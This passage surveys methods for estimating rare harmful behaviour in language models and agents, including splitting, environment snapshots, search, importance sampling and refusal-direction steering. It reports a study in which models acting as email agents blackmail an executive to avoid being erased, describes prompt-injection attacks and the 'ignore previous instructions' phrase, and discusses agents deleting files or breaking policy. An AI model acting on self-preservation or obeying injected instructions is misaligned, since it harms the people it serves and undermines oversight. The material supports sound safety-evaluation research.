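*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how a faulty guide affects sequential Monte Carlo, a close relative of the Weighted Ensemble method. Sequential Monte Carlo extends N prefixes, called particles, one step at a time. After each step, it weights each prefix by its new guide score divided by its previous score. It then resamples the whole set in proportion to these weights, without the bins that Weighted Ensemble uses. If the final score is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise, the method aims to sample from the tail distribution.

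Their main theorem limits the difference between that distribution and what the method actually produces. The measure is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of rollouts:

distance ≤ √(C/N) · (H + Σₕ √Dₕ)

H is the number of steps, and the sum runs over all steps but the last. C is the largest factor by which a single step can raise the true prefix value. Dₕ, the guide's error at step h, is the average factor by which the guide under-represents the prefixes of true harmful rollouts, minus one. It is zero for a perfect guide.

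This measure becomes large when a guide severely under-represents even a small share of the paths to harm. If 1% of harmful rollouts pass through prefixes that the guide under-represents by a factor of 1,000, these alone raise Dₕ to about 10.

In the earlier five-stage example, passing a stage raises the value tenfold, so C is 10 and H is 5. The theorem guarantees a distance of at most 0.1 with 25,000 particles if the guide is perfect, 81,000 if Dₕ is 1 at every intermediate step, and about 310,000 if Dₕ is 10. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the theorem gives an upper limit on the error.

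A few severe mistakes by the guide can make Dₕ very large, so Golowich and colleagues prove a second version that handles them separately. The tester picks a factor M. Harmful rollouts whose prefixes the guide under-represents by a factor of M or more count directly towards the error, and the number of particles needed for the rest grows in proportion to M. If the guide misses one cause of harm, the sample can therefore miss it too, even with many particles.

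Some error remains even with a perfect guide, because redrawing adds noise. Golowich and colleagues show that, because of this noise alone, ordinary sequential Monte Carlo may need a number of particles proportional to √H. Their modified method accepts or rejects each proposed step according to the guide, and it needs only one particle if the guide is perfect.

With an imperfect guide, any method that chooses its prefixes without looking ahead needs more particles as rollouts get longer. They prove that, for guides always within a factor of about 20 of the true value, the number of particles must grow at least as fast as log H / log log H, where H is the number of steps. This grows very slowly, and for ten thousand steps the theorem's formula gives about one particle. But the methods they analyse need far more than this minimum, and it is an open question whether looking ahead, for example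 with trial continuations, would close the gap.

Golowich and colleagues ran their experiments on single responses. In one, Qwen3-0.6B wrote 64-token stories under 50 guides of varying quality, and worse guides led to larger sampling errors, as the theory predicts. On ten mathematics problems, however, guides that were further from the true values often produced more correct answers. The researchers suspect that these guides were better at rejecting wrong partial solutions.

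In mathematics, one correct answer is enough. A harsh guide may likewise be the quickest way to find a single harmful example, but the examples it finds may not be representative.

### Learning a score from examples

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces a handmade progress score with one based on learned representations. An encoder turns each item into a list of numbers, and a "ruler" measures how close that list is to those of known failures, for example by its distance from their centre. The method then uses this measurement as the progress score in adaptive splitting.

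Wang and colleagues first tested it on a classifier of handwritten digits, estimating how often small changes to an image alter the predicted digit. A million random changes per image gave an average rate of 0.403%. Across 100 test images, the five best rulers had average absolute errors 400 to 500 times smaller than those of traditional splitting, which put the rate at 0.96%. Much of this advantage comes from comparison with a weak baseline, since they attribute traditional splitting's overestimates to a badly set threshold. It also used about a third fewer queries.

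Their language-model experiment concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a safety-trained model to comply with a harmful request. One model rewrote its attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over 20 turns, and Llama-Guard-3-8B judged the responses. The encoder used the judge's hidden states. The best ruler measured each response along the direction in which these states vary most, and its estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average. Estimates from a ruler carried over from the digit experiment differed by 56.6%.

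The reference rates had an average uncertainty of ±27.9%, so agreement to within 2.6% doesn't establish accuracy to within 2.6%. The method also depends on a correction from labelled data. It first estimates how often responses fall in a high-scoring region. The correction then multiplies this estimate by the region's precision (the share of its responses that are jailbreaks) and divides by its recall (the share of jailbreaks that fall in it). The result is exact by definition if the labelled data represent the population perfectly. When Wang and colleagues moved to a different style of attack, the old correction gave an error of about 42%, and a new correction reduced it to 2.93%.

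These jailbreaks weren't rare among the attacks either, which succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. Wang and colleagues obtained small rates by multiplying the success rate by an assumed fraction of users who are attackers, such as one in a thousand. The method also scores finished responses, so it provides good evidence that hidden states can separate harmful responses from harmless ones at that point, but it doesn't test whether they can do so halfway through.

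Wang and colleagues also prove that if no stage's estimate is too high on average, the final estimate has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times the quantity it estimates. There is no corresponding limit on underestimation, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test.

### Harms that give no early sign

Toxicity in a story comes in degrees, but many harmful acts by agents either happen or don't. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent whose combined tool calls delete important data. A judge that checks for deletion gives zero to every prefix before the deletion and to every rollout without one, so the tester can't use its scores to choose which prefixes to copy. Yang and colleagues conclude that a useful guide must come from something other than the definition of the harm.

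Activations may differ before a harmful act even when the judge's score does not. Suppose one prefix in a hundred contains a misread path, and only these prefixes can lead to a deletion, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. The overall rate is then 1 in 100,000. If activations identify these prefixes, the tester can start half her continuations from them instead of one in a hundred, and she will see fifty times as many deletions.

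This works only if the prefixes differ in value. If every prefix has the same 1 in 100,000 chance of a deletion at the last step, no guide can help, because no prefix is better than another. The tester could avoid regenerating the earlier steps, but she would still need about 100,000 attempts at the last step for each deletion. In the theorem by Golowich and colleagues, C would be 100,000, and the guarantee would require more than 100,000 particles even with a perfect guide.

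The evidence on both sides is indirect. Yang and colleagues argue from the definition of a yes-or-no harm, and their experiments use single responses, not agents. The judge's score did poorly on TinyStories, which supports their concern because it shows that a score can fail even for a harm that comes in degrees. The hybrid guide's better result on the same stories is the most direct support for the reply, but that guide switched partway through to the judge's graded score, which wouldn't help with a yes-or-no harm. Parulekar and Liu report that splitting in activation space gave fewer estimates of zero than the methods they compared it with, but they measured the next token, so their result doesn't show whether activations reveal a harm many steps away.

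A tester who has found even one harmful rollout can check whether her own agent shows early signs of that harm. She restarts the rollout from several points along it, runs many fresh continuations from each, and measures how often they end in harm. If that share rises well before the harmful act, a guide has an early difference to detect. If it stays near zero until the act, branching is unlikely to find that kind of harm much faster than naive sampling.

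## What changes when the rollout is an agent acting in an environment?

A tester needs only the text written so far to restart a single response halfway through. An agent's next tool result also depends on its environment, including the files on disk, the running programs and the rows in a database. An agent's prefix therefore consists of the text and the state of the environment at that moment.

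The proof that branching is unbiased still holds under this wider definition. A prefix's value equals its average value after the agent's next step, as long as the average covers the randomness of both the model and the environment. The tester doesn't need to know how likely any tool result was, because each copy gets its results from the environment. But every copy has to start from the state the original had reached.

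### Saving and restoring the environment

Suppose an agent has edited three files, started a database server and logged in to a website, and a tester wants to branch the rollout from that point. Copying the agent's folder reproduces the edits but not the server or the login. *BunshinRL* (2026), which describes a system for copying agents' workspaces during training, lists files, processes, memory and communication state as things a copy must include. The tester could instead start from the beginning and repeat every tool call. This takes longer, and the calls may give different results because of timing, background activity or new replies from remote services.

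Many agent frameworks restore only files. *DeltaBox* (2026) cites SWE-agent and OpenHands, two coding agents that reset their working folder with Git, a program that tracks versions of files. Undoing file edits leaves running programs as they were, so a server may still hold data from a file that no longer exists. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) suggests that copying files is enough for most current uses, because agents mainly keep their checkpoints in files. That may be true for a developer who wants an agent to retry a repair, but a tester measuring a rare harm needs closer copies, because even a small difference could change how often the harm occurs.

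A virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, allows fuller copies. For one common type, *DeltaBox* reports that saving the machine's memory takes 0.2 to 2 seconds and restoring it takes 0.12 to 0.7 seconds. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) describes how to clone a running container, a lighter kind of isolated environment, along with its processes, files, network connections and memory. The clones share data until one changes something, so each new clone needs few extra resources.

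Testers also need to check the clock and the agent's accounts when they restore a saved machine. The clock may still show the time of the save, and a website may have cancelled the agent's login since then. An agent with a five o'clock deadline may also act differently if its clock jumps past five.

Outside services are harder to copy. Restoring a local machine can't recall an email or reverse a bank transfer. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves and restores the affected state of remote services along with local files and processes. However, copies of an agent can have separate remote states only if the service supports independent branches. If ten copies share one test mailbox and one copy deletes an email, the other nine lose it too, and their later behaviour no longer occurs with the probabilities the tester wants to measure.

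*Fork, Explore, Commit* proposes holding back external actions until the user accepts a branch, and discarding them if the user abandons it. This would hold back a harmful email, but an agent waiting for a reply would never get one. The tester would have to simulate the reply, so her result would describe how the agent behaves with a simulated correspondent. Containment also matters more with branching than with naive sampling, because branching produces more harmful acts. In the idealised five-stage example, splitting generated about 100 hits using the compute of 1,000 rollouts, while naive sampling would produce an average of 0.01 hits with the same compute.

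Each copy needs fresh randomness in its tool results as well as its tokens. Events that have already happened, such as the arrival of an email the agent hasn't opened, must stay the same in every copy. The tester should draw later events, such as how long a download takes or what a simulated customer says next, anew for each copy.

*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) measures how often restored copies of a virtual machine depart from the original. Its agents operate desktop programs by mouse and keyboard. Before each action, the system tries up to three candidate actions in separate copies of the machine, then carries out the best one in the original. To make the copies, it saves the original's processor, memory, device and disk state, gives each copy its own full set of that state, repairs stale network connections and waits for the screen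 to settle.

Of 237,709 states, 2,298 (0.97%) did not match. Nguyen and colleagues labelled about 40 of the mismatches by hand. Around 70% of these were changes to web pages, such as different advertisements, and the rest were differences in how programs ran. In one case, Spotify took four seconds to install on the original machine and more than five on the copy.

Many of these mismatches, such as different advertisements or installation times, would not bias an estimate of a rate, because they also occur between ordinary runs. Systematic differences can bias it, for example if restored machines are always slower and the agent responds to delays by forcing commands through. A mismatch rate of 1% is also large compared with a harm rate of 1 in 100,000. If one mismatch in a thousand caused a harmful act that would not otherwise have happened, restoration alone would add about 1 in 100,000 to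 the harm rate per restored state. The study followed its copies for at most three steps, so it provides little evidence of how far they drift over a long run.

### What a shared prefix saves

Branching saves money because the agent generates the shared prefix only once. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, give the arithmetic for agent training, and it applies equally to testing. Let C_p be the cost of the prefix, C_c the cost of one continuation and K the number of continuations. Then

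- K separate rollouts cost K(C_p + C_c)
- K branches from one prefix cost C_p + K·C_c
- the saving is (K − 1)·C_p

If a full rollout takes one unit of time and the prefix takes up 80% of it, ten separate rollouts take 10 units, while ten branches take 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.8. With more branches, the average time per continuation approaches 0.2, so branching can reduce the total time by at most a factor of five. If saving the state takes time s and each restore takes time r, K branches add s + K·r to the total. With the virtual-machine times above, this overhead is negligible for a prefix that takes minutes to generate.

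The saving in cost overstates the gain in precision, because continuations of one prefix say nothing about other prefixes. Suppose the tester generates m independent prefixes, continues each one K times and averages the results. With ψ for the prefix value, the variance of her estimate is

( Var(ψ) + E[ψ(1 − ψ)]/K ) / m

Extra continuations reduce only the second term. For a fixed budget, the best number of continuations is

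K = √( (C_p/C_c) · E[ψ(1 − ψ)] / Var(ψ) )

In the earlier misread-path example, one prefix in a hundred has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a deletion, and the rest have none. If the prefix makes up 80% of the cost of a rollout, the best number of continuations per prefix, K, is about 64, and the tester gets the same precision as naive sampling for about a quarter of the money. If she can recognise the misread paths, she can continue those prefixes 700 times each and every other prefix once, which cuts the cost to about 1/170 of that of naive sampling. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from knowing which prefixes to continue many times.

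### Searching for harm instead of sampling it

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* that testers should measure agent safety "by *search*, not sampling". Their method, BOA, explores the tree of rollouts that one agent could produce on one task.

1. From the current point, the model generates up to ten alternative continuations of four tokens each, called chunks.
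2. BOA drops any chunk whose probability weight is below a cut-off.
3. It scores the remaining chunks for safety. A finished rollout gets the judge's verdict, and an unfinished one gets the average verdict on several trial continuations.
4. It passes the scores back up the tree, giving each branching point the probability-weighted average of the scores below it.
5. It picks the next point to extend. Near the start of a turn it favours variety, and further on it favours branches that look likely to end in harm.

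When a turn ends in a tool call, the environment runs the call, and the result starts a new tree for the next turn. BOA explores these turns breadth-first, covering one level of the conversation before moving to the next. It counts malformed tool calls as safe because they never reach the environment.

The formal definition sets a lower limit on how improbable a rollout can be and still count. Long rollouts always have tiny probabilities, so the limit depends on the length n:

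τ(n) = ε · Lₙ

Lₙ is the average probability of the first n tokens, taken over the rollouts that the agent would actually produce, and the user chooses the fraction ε. The safety score is then

S = (total probability of safe rollouts above the limit) / (total probability of all rollouts above the limit)

A score of 1 means that every rollout above the limit is safe.

Lin and colleagues tested four models on 72 Agent-SafetyBench tasks, which tempt or trick agents into unsafe behaviour. They chose some tasks where all four models' greedy rollouts were safe, some where all four were unsafe, and some where the results were mixed. (The sampling recipe they describe gives 48 tasks, not 72.) BOA had ten minutes per task and found unsafe rollouts on some tasks where the greedy rollout was safe. The average score over all tasks was 0.53 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-70B. On the mixed tasks,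 Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.55 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.18.

They also used BOA to compare attacks and defences on seven cases of prompt injection, in which text returned by a tool contains hidden instructions for the agent. The table gives the average safety scores, followed by the cost per task in the main experiment. The "instructional" defence tells the agent not to trust outside instructions, and the "sandwich" defence adds general safety rules. For the last attack column, they removed the phrase telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions.

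| Model | No defence | Instructional | Sandwich | No defence, phrase removed | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.396 | 0.825 | 0.327 | 0.176 | 92,900 | 358 s |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.423 | 0.925 | 0.909 | 0.086 | 6,700 | 122 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.803 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.639 | 12,800 | 139 s |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.812 | 0.939 | 0.876 | 0.679 | 1,100 | 190 s |

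Removing the phrase made the attack stronger against every model. Lin and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to recognise such obvious wording. Llama-3.1-8B used so many tokens because it kept making invalid tool calls and retrying them.

In the experiments, the score is the fraction of explored rollouts that the judge labels safe. Every rollout counts equally, so the score is not the probability in the formal definition. BOA explores the branches that look unsafe, so the fraction depends on where it searched. Suppose an agent gives the same safe refusal 99% of the time, and BOA finds that refusal along with nine unsafe rollouts that share the other 1%. The fraction is 10%, but the probability-weighted score is 99%. The published scores may still be useful for ranking models and defences, but a score of 0.53 does not mean that the agent misbehaves in 47% of its runs.

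The probability-weighted score can instead miss harmful behaviour that is spread across many improbable rollouts. Suppose the agent refuses in the same words 99% of the time and otherwise deletes the user's files, after reasoning that is equally likely to take any of a million wordings. Each harmful rollout then has a probability of 1 in 100 million. If ε is 1 in 1,000, only the refusal is above the limit, so the agent gets a perfect score. Naive sampling would have a 95% chance of finding a deletion within 300 runs.

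The limit can exclude most of an agent's ordinary behaviour. Lₙ is an average, so a few unusually probable texts can dominate it, even though Lin and colleagues describe it as the likelihood of a typical text. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens, each time choosing between one with probability 80% and another with probability 20%. A typical text contains 20 of the less likely tokens, and its probability is about 100,000 times lower than Lₙ. With ε at 1 in 1,000, only 19% of the texts the model writes are above the limit.

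Search does have an advantage when most of the harm lies on one path. If an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of issuing a particular destructive command, naive sampling needs about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A search with a low enough probability limit can try the command directly. The probabilities of the distinct harmful rollouts it finds also add up to a lower bound on the rate of harm, if the judge is right and the tool results are fixed, as BOA assumes. For long rollouts this bound is usually far too low to be useful. A 300-token rollout whose tokens each have a probability of 80% has an overall probability of about 10⁻²⁹, so even a billion such rollouts would add up to only about 10⁻²⁰.

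The experiments don't settle whether search beats sampling, because Lin and colleagues compared BOA with a single greedy rollout per task. They say BOA used about as much compute as 10 to 20 samples for most models, but they did not report what that many ordinary samples would have found. The harms also weren't rare, with average scores near one half. The search on Llama-3.1-70B must also have been small, unless its count of 1,100 tokens leaves out trial continuations, because five trial continuations of 100 tokens each would use up that total after about two chunks.

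### Changing what the user says

When an agent serves customers, their behaviour is also a source of randomness. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) branch rollouts on this behaviour with a method called DIVERT. They tested agents on τ-bench, a benchmark of airline, retail and telecom support tasks in which a second language model plays the customer and a program checks the result.

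DIVERT first runs several full conversations. Before each customer message, it saves the conversation, the agent's internal state, the database behind the tools, the simulated customer's state and the random seed. A language model then reads a finished conversation and picks the customer message whose replacement would most change the agent's behaviour. It writes three alternatives that keep the customer's goal but challenge the agent. DIVERT chooses the one least similar in meaning to the original, restores the state saved before that message and continues the conversation from there.

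In one task, the simulated customer falsely claims to have bought travel insurance. In the original conversation, he offers a receipt, and the agent finds no insurance on record and passes him to a human. In the branch, he supplies a made-up insurance confirmation number, and the agent cancels the reservation, violating the airline's policy.

Nakash and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately, using GPT-OSS-120B as the agent and twelve conversations per task. The table gives averages over the three kinds of task.

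| Conversations per task | Failures per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 full conversations | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 full, 4 branches, customer continues as usual | 15.1 | 75 |
| The same, with a reply written to challenge the agent | 15.8 | 80 |
| The same, with the least similar of three replies | 16.2 | 81 |

Branching alone (second row) found 11% more failures per token, because the agent didn't have to repeat the opening of each conversation. But it found failures in fewer tasks, probably because branches that share an opening tend to go wrong in similar ways. Changing the customer's reply brought the number of tasks with failures back up, and the full method found 19% more failures per token than full conversations.

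On the airline tasks, a branch used about 20% fewer agent tokens than a full conversation (3,273 against 4,069). Counting the tokens used to choose the message and write the replies, the saving was 16% of all tokens. The savings are modest because customer-service conversations are short and DIVERT often branches early. Branching could save more with an agent that works for hours before doing anything risky.

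The tester can't tell from DIVERT's results how often the failures it finds would occur with real customers. Suppose one real customer in 1,000 gives a false confirmation number, and the agent then wrongly cancels half the time. This failure would occur with 1 in 2,000 real customers, but if DIVERT always chooses that reply, half of its branches fail. To correct the count, the tester would have to weight each branch by the probability of the reply among real customers divided by its probability under DIVERT's selection procedure, and she knows neither probability.

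The choice of branching point is another problem. The proof for Weighted Ensemble allows the tester to use any information available at a checkpoint, but DIVERT's model reads the whole conversation, including the ending, before choosing where to branch. It may therefore tend to pick moments just before something went wrong, and ordinary weights don't correct for this tendency.

Even the unbranched conversations only approximate real use. Nakash and colleagues had a language model check the simulated airline customers, and it judged that the customer was not pursuing the task's purpose in 28% of the ordinary messages and 25% of the branched ones. DIVERT is a more efficient way to find varied faults, but the failures it was tested on were common. GPT-OSS-120B failed 144 of 278 tasks with one ordinary conversation per task, so the results provide little evidence about harms that occur once in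 100,000 runs.

### Finding the step that decides the outcome

Branching can also show which part of a harmful rollout caused the harm. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a fictional scenario where a model acts as a company's email agent. The emails reveal that the company will erase the agent at five o'clock, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models blackmail him in response. All the emails are in the prompt and the rollout ends with the model's reply, so the researchers could branch by copying text and had no environment to restore.

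The researchers took four reasoning models and collected from each 20 chains of reasoning that led to blackmail. For each sentence in these chains, they removed that sentence and everything after it, then generated 100 new continuations. A judge model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. They measured a sentence's importance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of outcomes with and without it, which is zero when the two distributions are the same.

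A model often repeats a deleted idea a few sentences later, which hides the effect of deleting it. Macar and colleagues therefore counted how many times they had to resample before the idea no longer reappeared, and called this number the idea's resilience. They then measured the idea's importance again, using only continuations in which it never returned.

Statements about self-preservation, such as the model declaring that its survival comes first, disappeared after about one to four rounds. Removing them hardly changed the outcome (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the talk of survival looks more like a justification than a cause. They call this a null finding and caution that the written reasoning may not reflect everything that happens inside the model.

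The study also shows why a branch should contain only text that the target model would write itself. The researchers inserted sentences of doubt or ethical concern into the models' reasoning. In the blackmail scenario, the models continued as if the inserted sentence were absent after 24.5% of handwritten insertions, but after only 11.4% of insertions that the same model had generated at that point. A tester who edits prefixes by hand may therefore be measuring how the agent reacts to odd text.

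None of this gives a rate of blackmail, because every chain the researchers started from had already ended in it. Prefixes from known hits are more dangerous than average, and a result by Zhao and colleagues shows by how much. They prove it for the actions an agent takes in successful runs, but the same algebra applies to the prefixes of harmful ones. The average value of a prefix taken from a hit is

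p + Var(ψ)/p

In the misread-path example, p is 1 in 100,000, but the prefixes of harmful rollouts have an average value of 1 in 1,000. A tester who continued only those prefixes and mistook the result for the natural rate would overestimate that rate a hundredfold.

Splitting works best when the prefix value rises in several stages. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) measures how this value changes during coding agents' runs by restarting each run from many points and counting how often the agent completes its task. In a run on the plotting library Matplotlib, 9 of 32 continuations from step 5 succeeded. At step 6 the agent ran a harmless file search based on a wrong theory of the bug, and none of the 32 continuations from there succeeded. Three judge models attributed the failure to step 17, where the agent first stated the wrong theory in full. In a run on the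 algebra library SymPy, the success rate instead fell gradually over about twenty steps.

These are failures to complete a task rather than harms, but they show that a run's likely outcome can change well before a judge reading the text detects the change.

*Thought Branches*, which also appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, found gradual change too, using multiple-choice questions. The researchers gave a model a hint towards a wrong answer, then copied growing portions of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. As they copied more, the chance of the wrong answer mostly rose in small steps. If harmful behaviour in agents often develops this way, splitting has intermediate stages to work with.

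### Weighted splitting has not reached agents

No study published by November 2026 appears to have used weighted splitting to measure the rate of a harmful behaviour in tool-using agents. Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues apply splitting to model responses. Yang and colleagues also experiment on model responses, although they motivate their research with agents that act for long periods without supervision. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses subset simulation, which is closely related to multilevel splitting, but it varies the prompts and takes one deterministic response to each.

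Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If each virtual machine has four gigabytes of memory, saving 1,000 prefixes at a checkpoint takes about four terabytes plus space for the disks, or less if the copies share unchanged data. Running all the machines at once would be expensive, but the tester can run them in batches between checkpoints. She would still need a progress score that works on agents.

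## Can a more harmful version of the model be used to measure the safer one?

A tester without a good progress score can change the model instead of choosing among its prefixes. She samples from a more harmful version, the proposal q, and weights the samples to correct the estimate for the target model, p. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

### Where the weights come from

The rate of harm is the total probability of all harmful rollouts:

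p(E) = Σ p(y) · 1[y ∈ E] = Σ q(y) · (p(y)/q(y)) · 1[y ∈ E]

The second form multiplies and divides each term by q(y), which leaves the total unchanged but makes it an average over rollouts drawn from the proposal. The tester can therefore estimate it by drawing N rollouts from q, adding up the weights w(y) = p(y)/q(y) of the hits, and dividing by N.

This estimate is unbiased if q(y) is above zero for every harmful rollout that the target model can produce. Statisticians call this the support condition. If the proposal cannot produce some kind of harm, the estimate leaves that harm out, however many samples the tester draws.

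An agent's rollout also contains tool results, and the tester can seldom calculate how likely those were. Fortunately, she doesn't need to. Let aₜ be the text the model writes at step t, oₜ the tool result that follows, and Hₜ everything that came before. Writing e for the environment's probabilities, the rollout has probability

p(y) = Π p(aₜ | Hₜ) · Π e(oₜ | Hₜ, aₜ)

under the target model. Under the proposal, q replaces p and the second product stays the same. It therefore cancels, leaving

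w(y) = Π p(aₜ | Hₜ) / q(aₜ | Hₜ)

Each factor is a product over the tokens the model wrote at that step. Suppose the target model issues a delete command once in 10,000 runs, the proposal issues it once in ten runs, and a file server carries out the command a tenth of the time. The rate of deletion is then 1 in 100,000 for the target and 1 in 100 for the proposal, so each deletion gets a weight of 1 in 1,000. The tester can calculate that weight from the two models' probabilities of writing the command, without knowing how often the server carries it out.

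The cancellation requires both models to face the same environment. It fails if a simulated customer can see a harmful system prompt that only the proposal receives, or if the proposal runs more slowly and so causes more web requests to time out. When an agent's software replaces a long history with a summary written by the model, the product should also include the summary's tokens.

### A worked example

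Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000, and 20% of the proposal's rollouts are hits with nearly equal weights. Each hit then has a weight of about 0.00001/0.2, or 1 in 20,000. In 500 rollouts the tester expects 100 hits, and her estimate is 100 × (1/20,000)/500, which is 1 in 100,000. Only the number of hits varies from one repetition to the next, so the relative error is

√(0.8 / (500 × 0.2)) ≈ 9%

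Naive sampling would need about 12.5 million rollouts for the same precision.

Most of this gain depends on the equal weights. In their paper on a method called Iterative Unalignment, Yang and colleagues split the squared relative error into two parts:

(1/N) · [ (1 − q(E))/q(E) + χ²/q(E) ]

Here q(E) is the share of the proposal's rollouts that are hits. χ² measures how uneven the hits' weights are. It is the variance of the weights across the proposal's hits, divided by the square of their mean. The first part falls as hits become more common, and the second is zero when all hits have the same weight.

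Now suppose the target model has two equally common ways of doing harm, and the proposal produces the first in 19.8% of rollouts and the second in 0.2%. The share of hits is still 20%, but a hit of the second kind weighs 99 times as much as one of the first. The relative error of an estimate from 500 rollouts rises from 9% to 50%. In 37% of repetitions the second kind doesn't appear at all, and the estimate is about half the true rate. The tester would then see about 100 hits with equal weights and couldn't tell from them that the estimate was too low.

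Yang and colleagues call this *under-coverage*, meaning that the proposal gives some harmful rollouts too little probability compared with what the target model gives them. A more harmful model is therefore not automatically a better proposal. The proposal should do harm in the same ways as the target and in roughly the same proportions, but more often.

### Steering the model's activations

Angell and colleagues make their proposal by activation steering, which changes the model's internal activations as it runs and leaves its trained parameters alone. To weaken a model's refusals, they record its activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtract one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length one, is a candidate "refusal direction", u. They try many layers and token positions and keep a direction whose removal makes the model comply with harmful requests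 while changing little on harmless ones. During generation, they replace each activation x with

x − λ(u · x)u

where λ is between 0 and 1. At 1 this removes everything that lies along the refusal direction. A high λ gives more hits, but it also moves the proposal further from the target, which makes the weights less even.

Two more settings keep the proposal close to the target model. In *mixing*, each token is drawn from a blend of the steered and unsteered probabilities. The blend gives some probability to every token the target might write, so the support condition holds, but the weights can still be very uneven over a long response. In *switching*, the steered model writes the first few tokens and the target model writes the rest, so only the opening affects the weight. This should work well when the opening words decide whether the model refuses.

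The best proposal would be the tail distribution itself, and Angell and colleagues look for the settings that come closest to it. They first draw responses x₁, …, x_k using randomly chosen settings. For each candidate group of settings φ, they then calculate

−(1/k) Σ wᵢ · 1[xᵢ ∈ E] · log q_φ(xᵢ)

and pick the φ with the lowest value. In other words, they choose the proposal that gives the highest average log-probability to the harmful responses already found, after weighting those responses to represent the target. Scoring a new candidate requires no new responses, only one pass of the model over each old one. They run this search on 10% of the requests and use the chosen proposal for all of them.

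They tested the method on single responses, first with the 313 harmful requests and five safety-trained models from their repeated-sampling experiment. For each request, they compared an estimate from 1,000 weighted samples with one from 10,000 naive samples, and most pairs agreed closely. They then tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 20 leading but harmless questions for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 for hallucination (making up facts), steering the models along directions associated with each trait. The weighted estimates were at least as accurate as the naive ones at every sample size, and their advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer than hallucination.

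In their paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Angell and colleagues report matching the naive estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In one example, they estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, the 10,000 naive samples they compare against would contain one hit on average, so the naive estimate has a relative error of about 100%. If 500 weighted samples are as informative as 10,000 naive ones, they have the same error. The real saving may be larger, but the naive estimate is too imprecise to show it.

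The published comparison also leaves out requests for which the reference found no harm. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, its reference rate is at least 1 in 10,000. The comparison therefore provides good evidence for rates of 1 in 1,000 and above, but little evidence about much rarer harms.

Some of Angell and colleagues' estimates are far too low to check by naive sampling. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated that Phi-4 produces harm at a rate of 5 in a trillion, compared with 1.5 in 1,000 for a rewording of the same request. Naive sampling supports the high estimates. When they drew 100 responses to each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B produced harm on 11% of the original requests and on 61% of the rewordings with the highest estimates. The unchecked estimate of 5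 in a trillion could mean that harm is extremely rare, or that the steered model produces harm in ways the target almost never would, while the sample misses the ways the target would.

Searching for settings also takes compute, which Angell and colleagues spread over hundreds of requests. A tester with only one prompt must use it all on that prompt, and in the TinyStories comparison by Liu and colleagues, the search used up most of the samples.

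For conversations of several turns, Angell and colleagues propose the product derived above, with a simulated user in place of the tools, but they did not test it. For models that reason before they answer, the weight must include the reasoning tokens even if the judge sees only the answer. Extra turns and reasoning tokens both make the product longer, and the weights tend to become more uneven with length. The example commands in the published code, *LMTailRisk*, limit responses to 150 tokens for harmful requests and 1,000 for sycophancy, while an agent may write many thousands of tokens in one run.

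### Training the proposal in rounds

Angell and colleagues need examples of the behaviour to find a steering direction, and hits to choose the settings. In Iterative Unalignment, Yang and colleagues need no hits to start training the proposal. They add a small set of trainable parameters to a copy of the target model and repeat the following round 300 times.

1. Draw 128 outputs from the current proposal.
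2. Score each output with a *surrogate*, a smooth stand-in for the harmful event that gives useful values even when no output is a hit. If the event is that a certain token appears, the surrogate is the average log-probability of that token over all positions.
3. Measure how far the proposal's next-token probabilities have moved from the target's at each position, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
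4. Adjust the trainable parameters to raise the surrogate and limit the divergence.
5. Increase the penalty on divergence if the weights have become too uneven, and relax it if they are more even than necessary.

After the last round, they freeze the proposal and draw a fresh set of weighted samples for the estimate.

The fifth step relies on the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted samples that would give the same precision as the weighted set. While fewer than 10% of outputs are hits, Yang and colleagues aim for an effective sample size of 0.5% of the batch. After that, they calculate it over the hits alone and aim for 10% of the number of hits. In the worked example above, weights that uneven would raise the relative error of 500 samples from 9% to about 31%. Yang and colleagues warn that the measure covers only the hits in the batch, so a proposal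 that never produces one kind of harm can still score well.

They tested the method on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion), using single texts of 10 to 50 tokens. Most of the 319 events were the appearance of one rare token. Others required three tokens, or a high score from a simple profanity classifier. The token events are artificial, but ordinary samples can establish the rare token's rate to within about 1% even if it never appears, because the model's output includes its exact probability at each position.

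In one test, GPT-2 had a 1.44 in 100 million chance of writing the token "soDeliveryDate" within ten tokens. The trained proposal wrote it in 26% of samples, and weighting the samples gave an estimate of 1.29 in 100 million.

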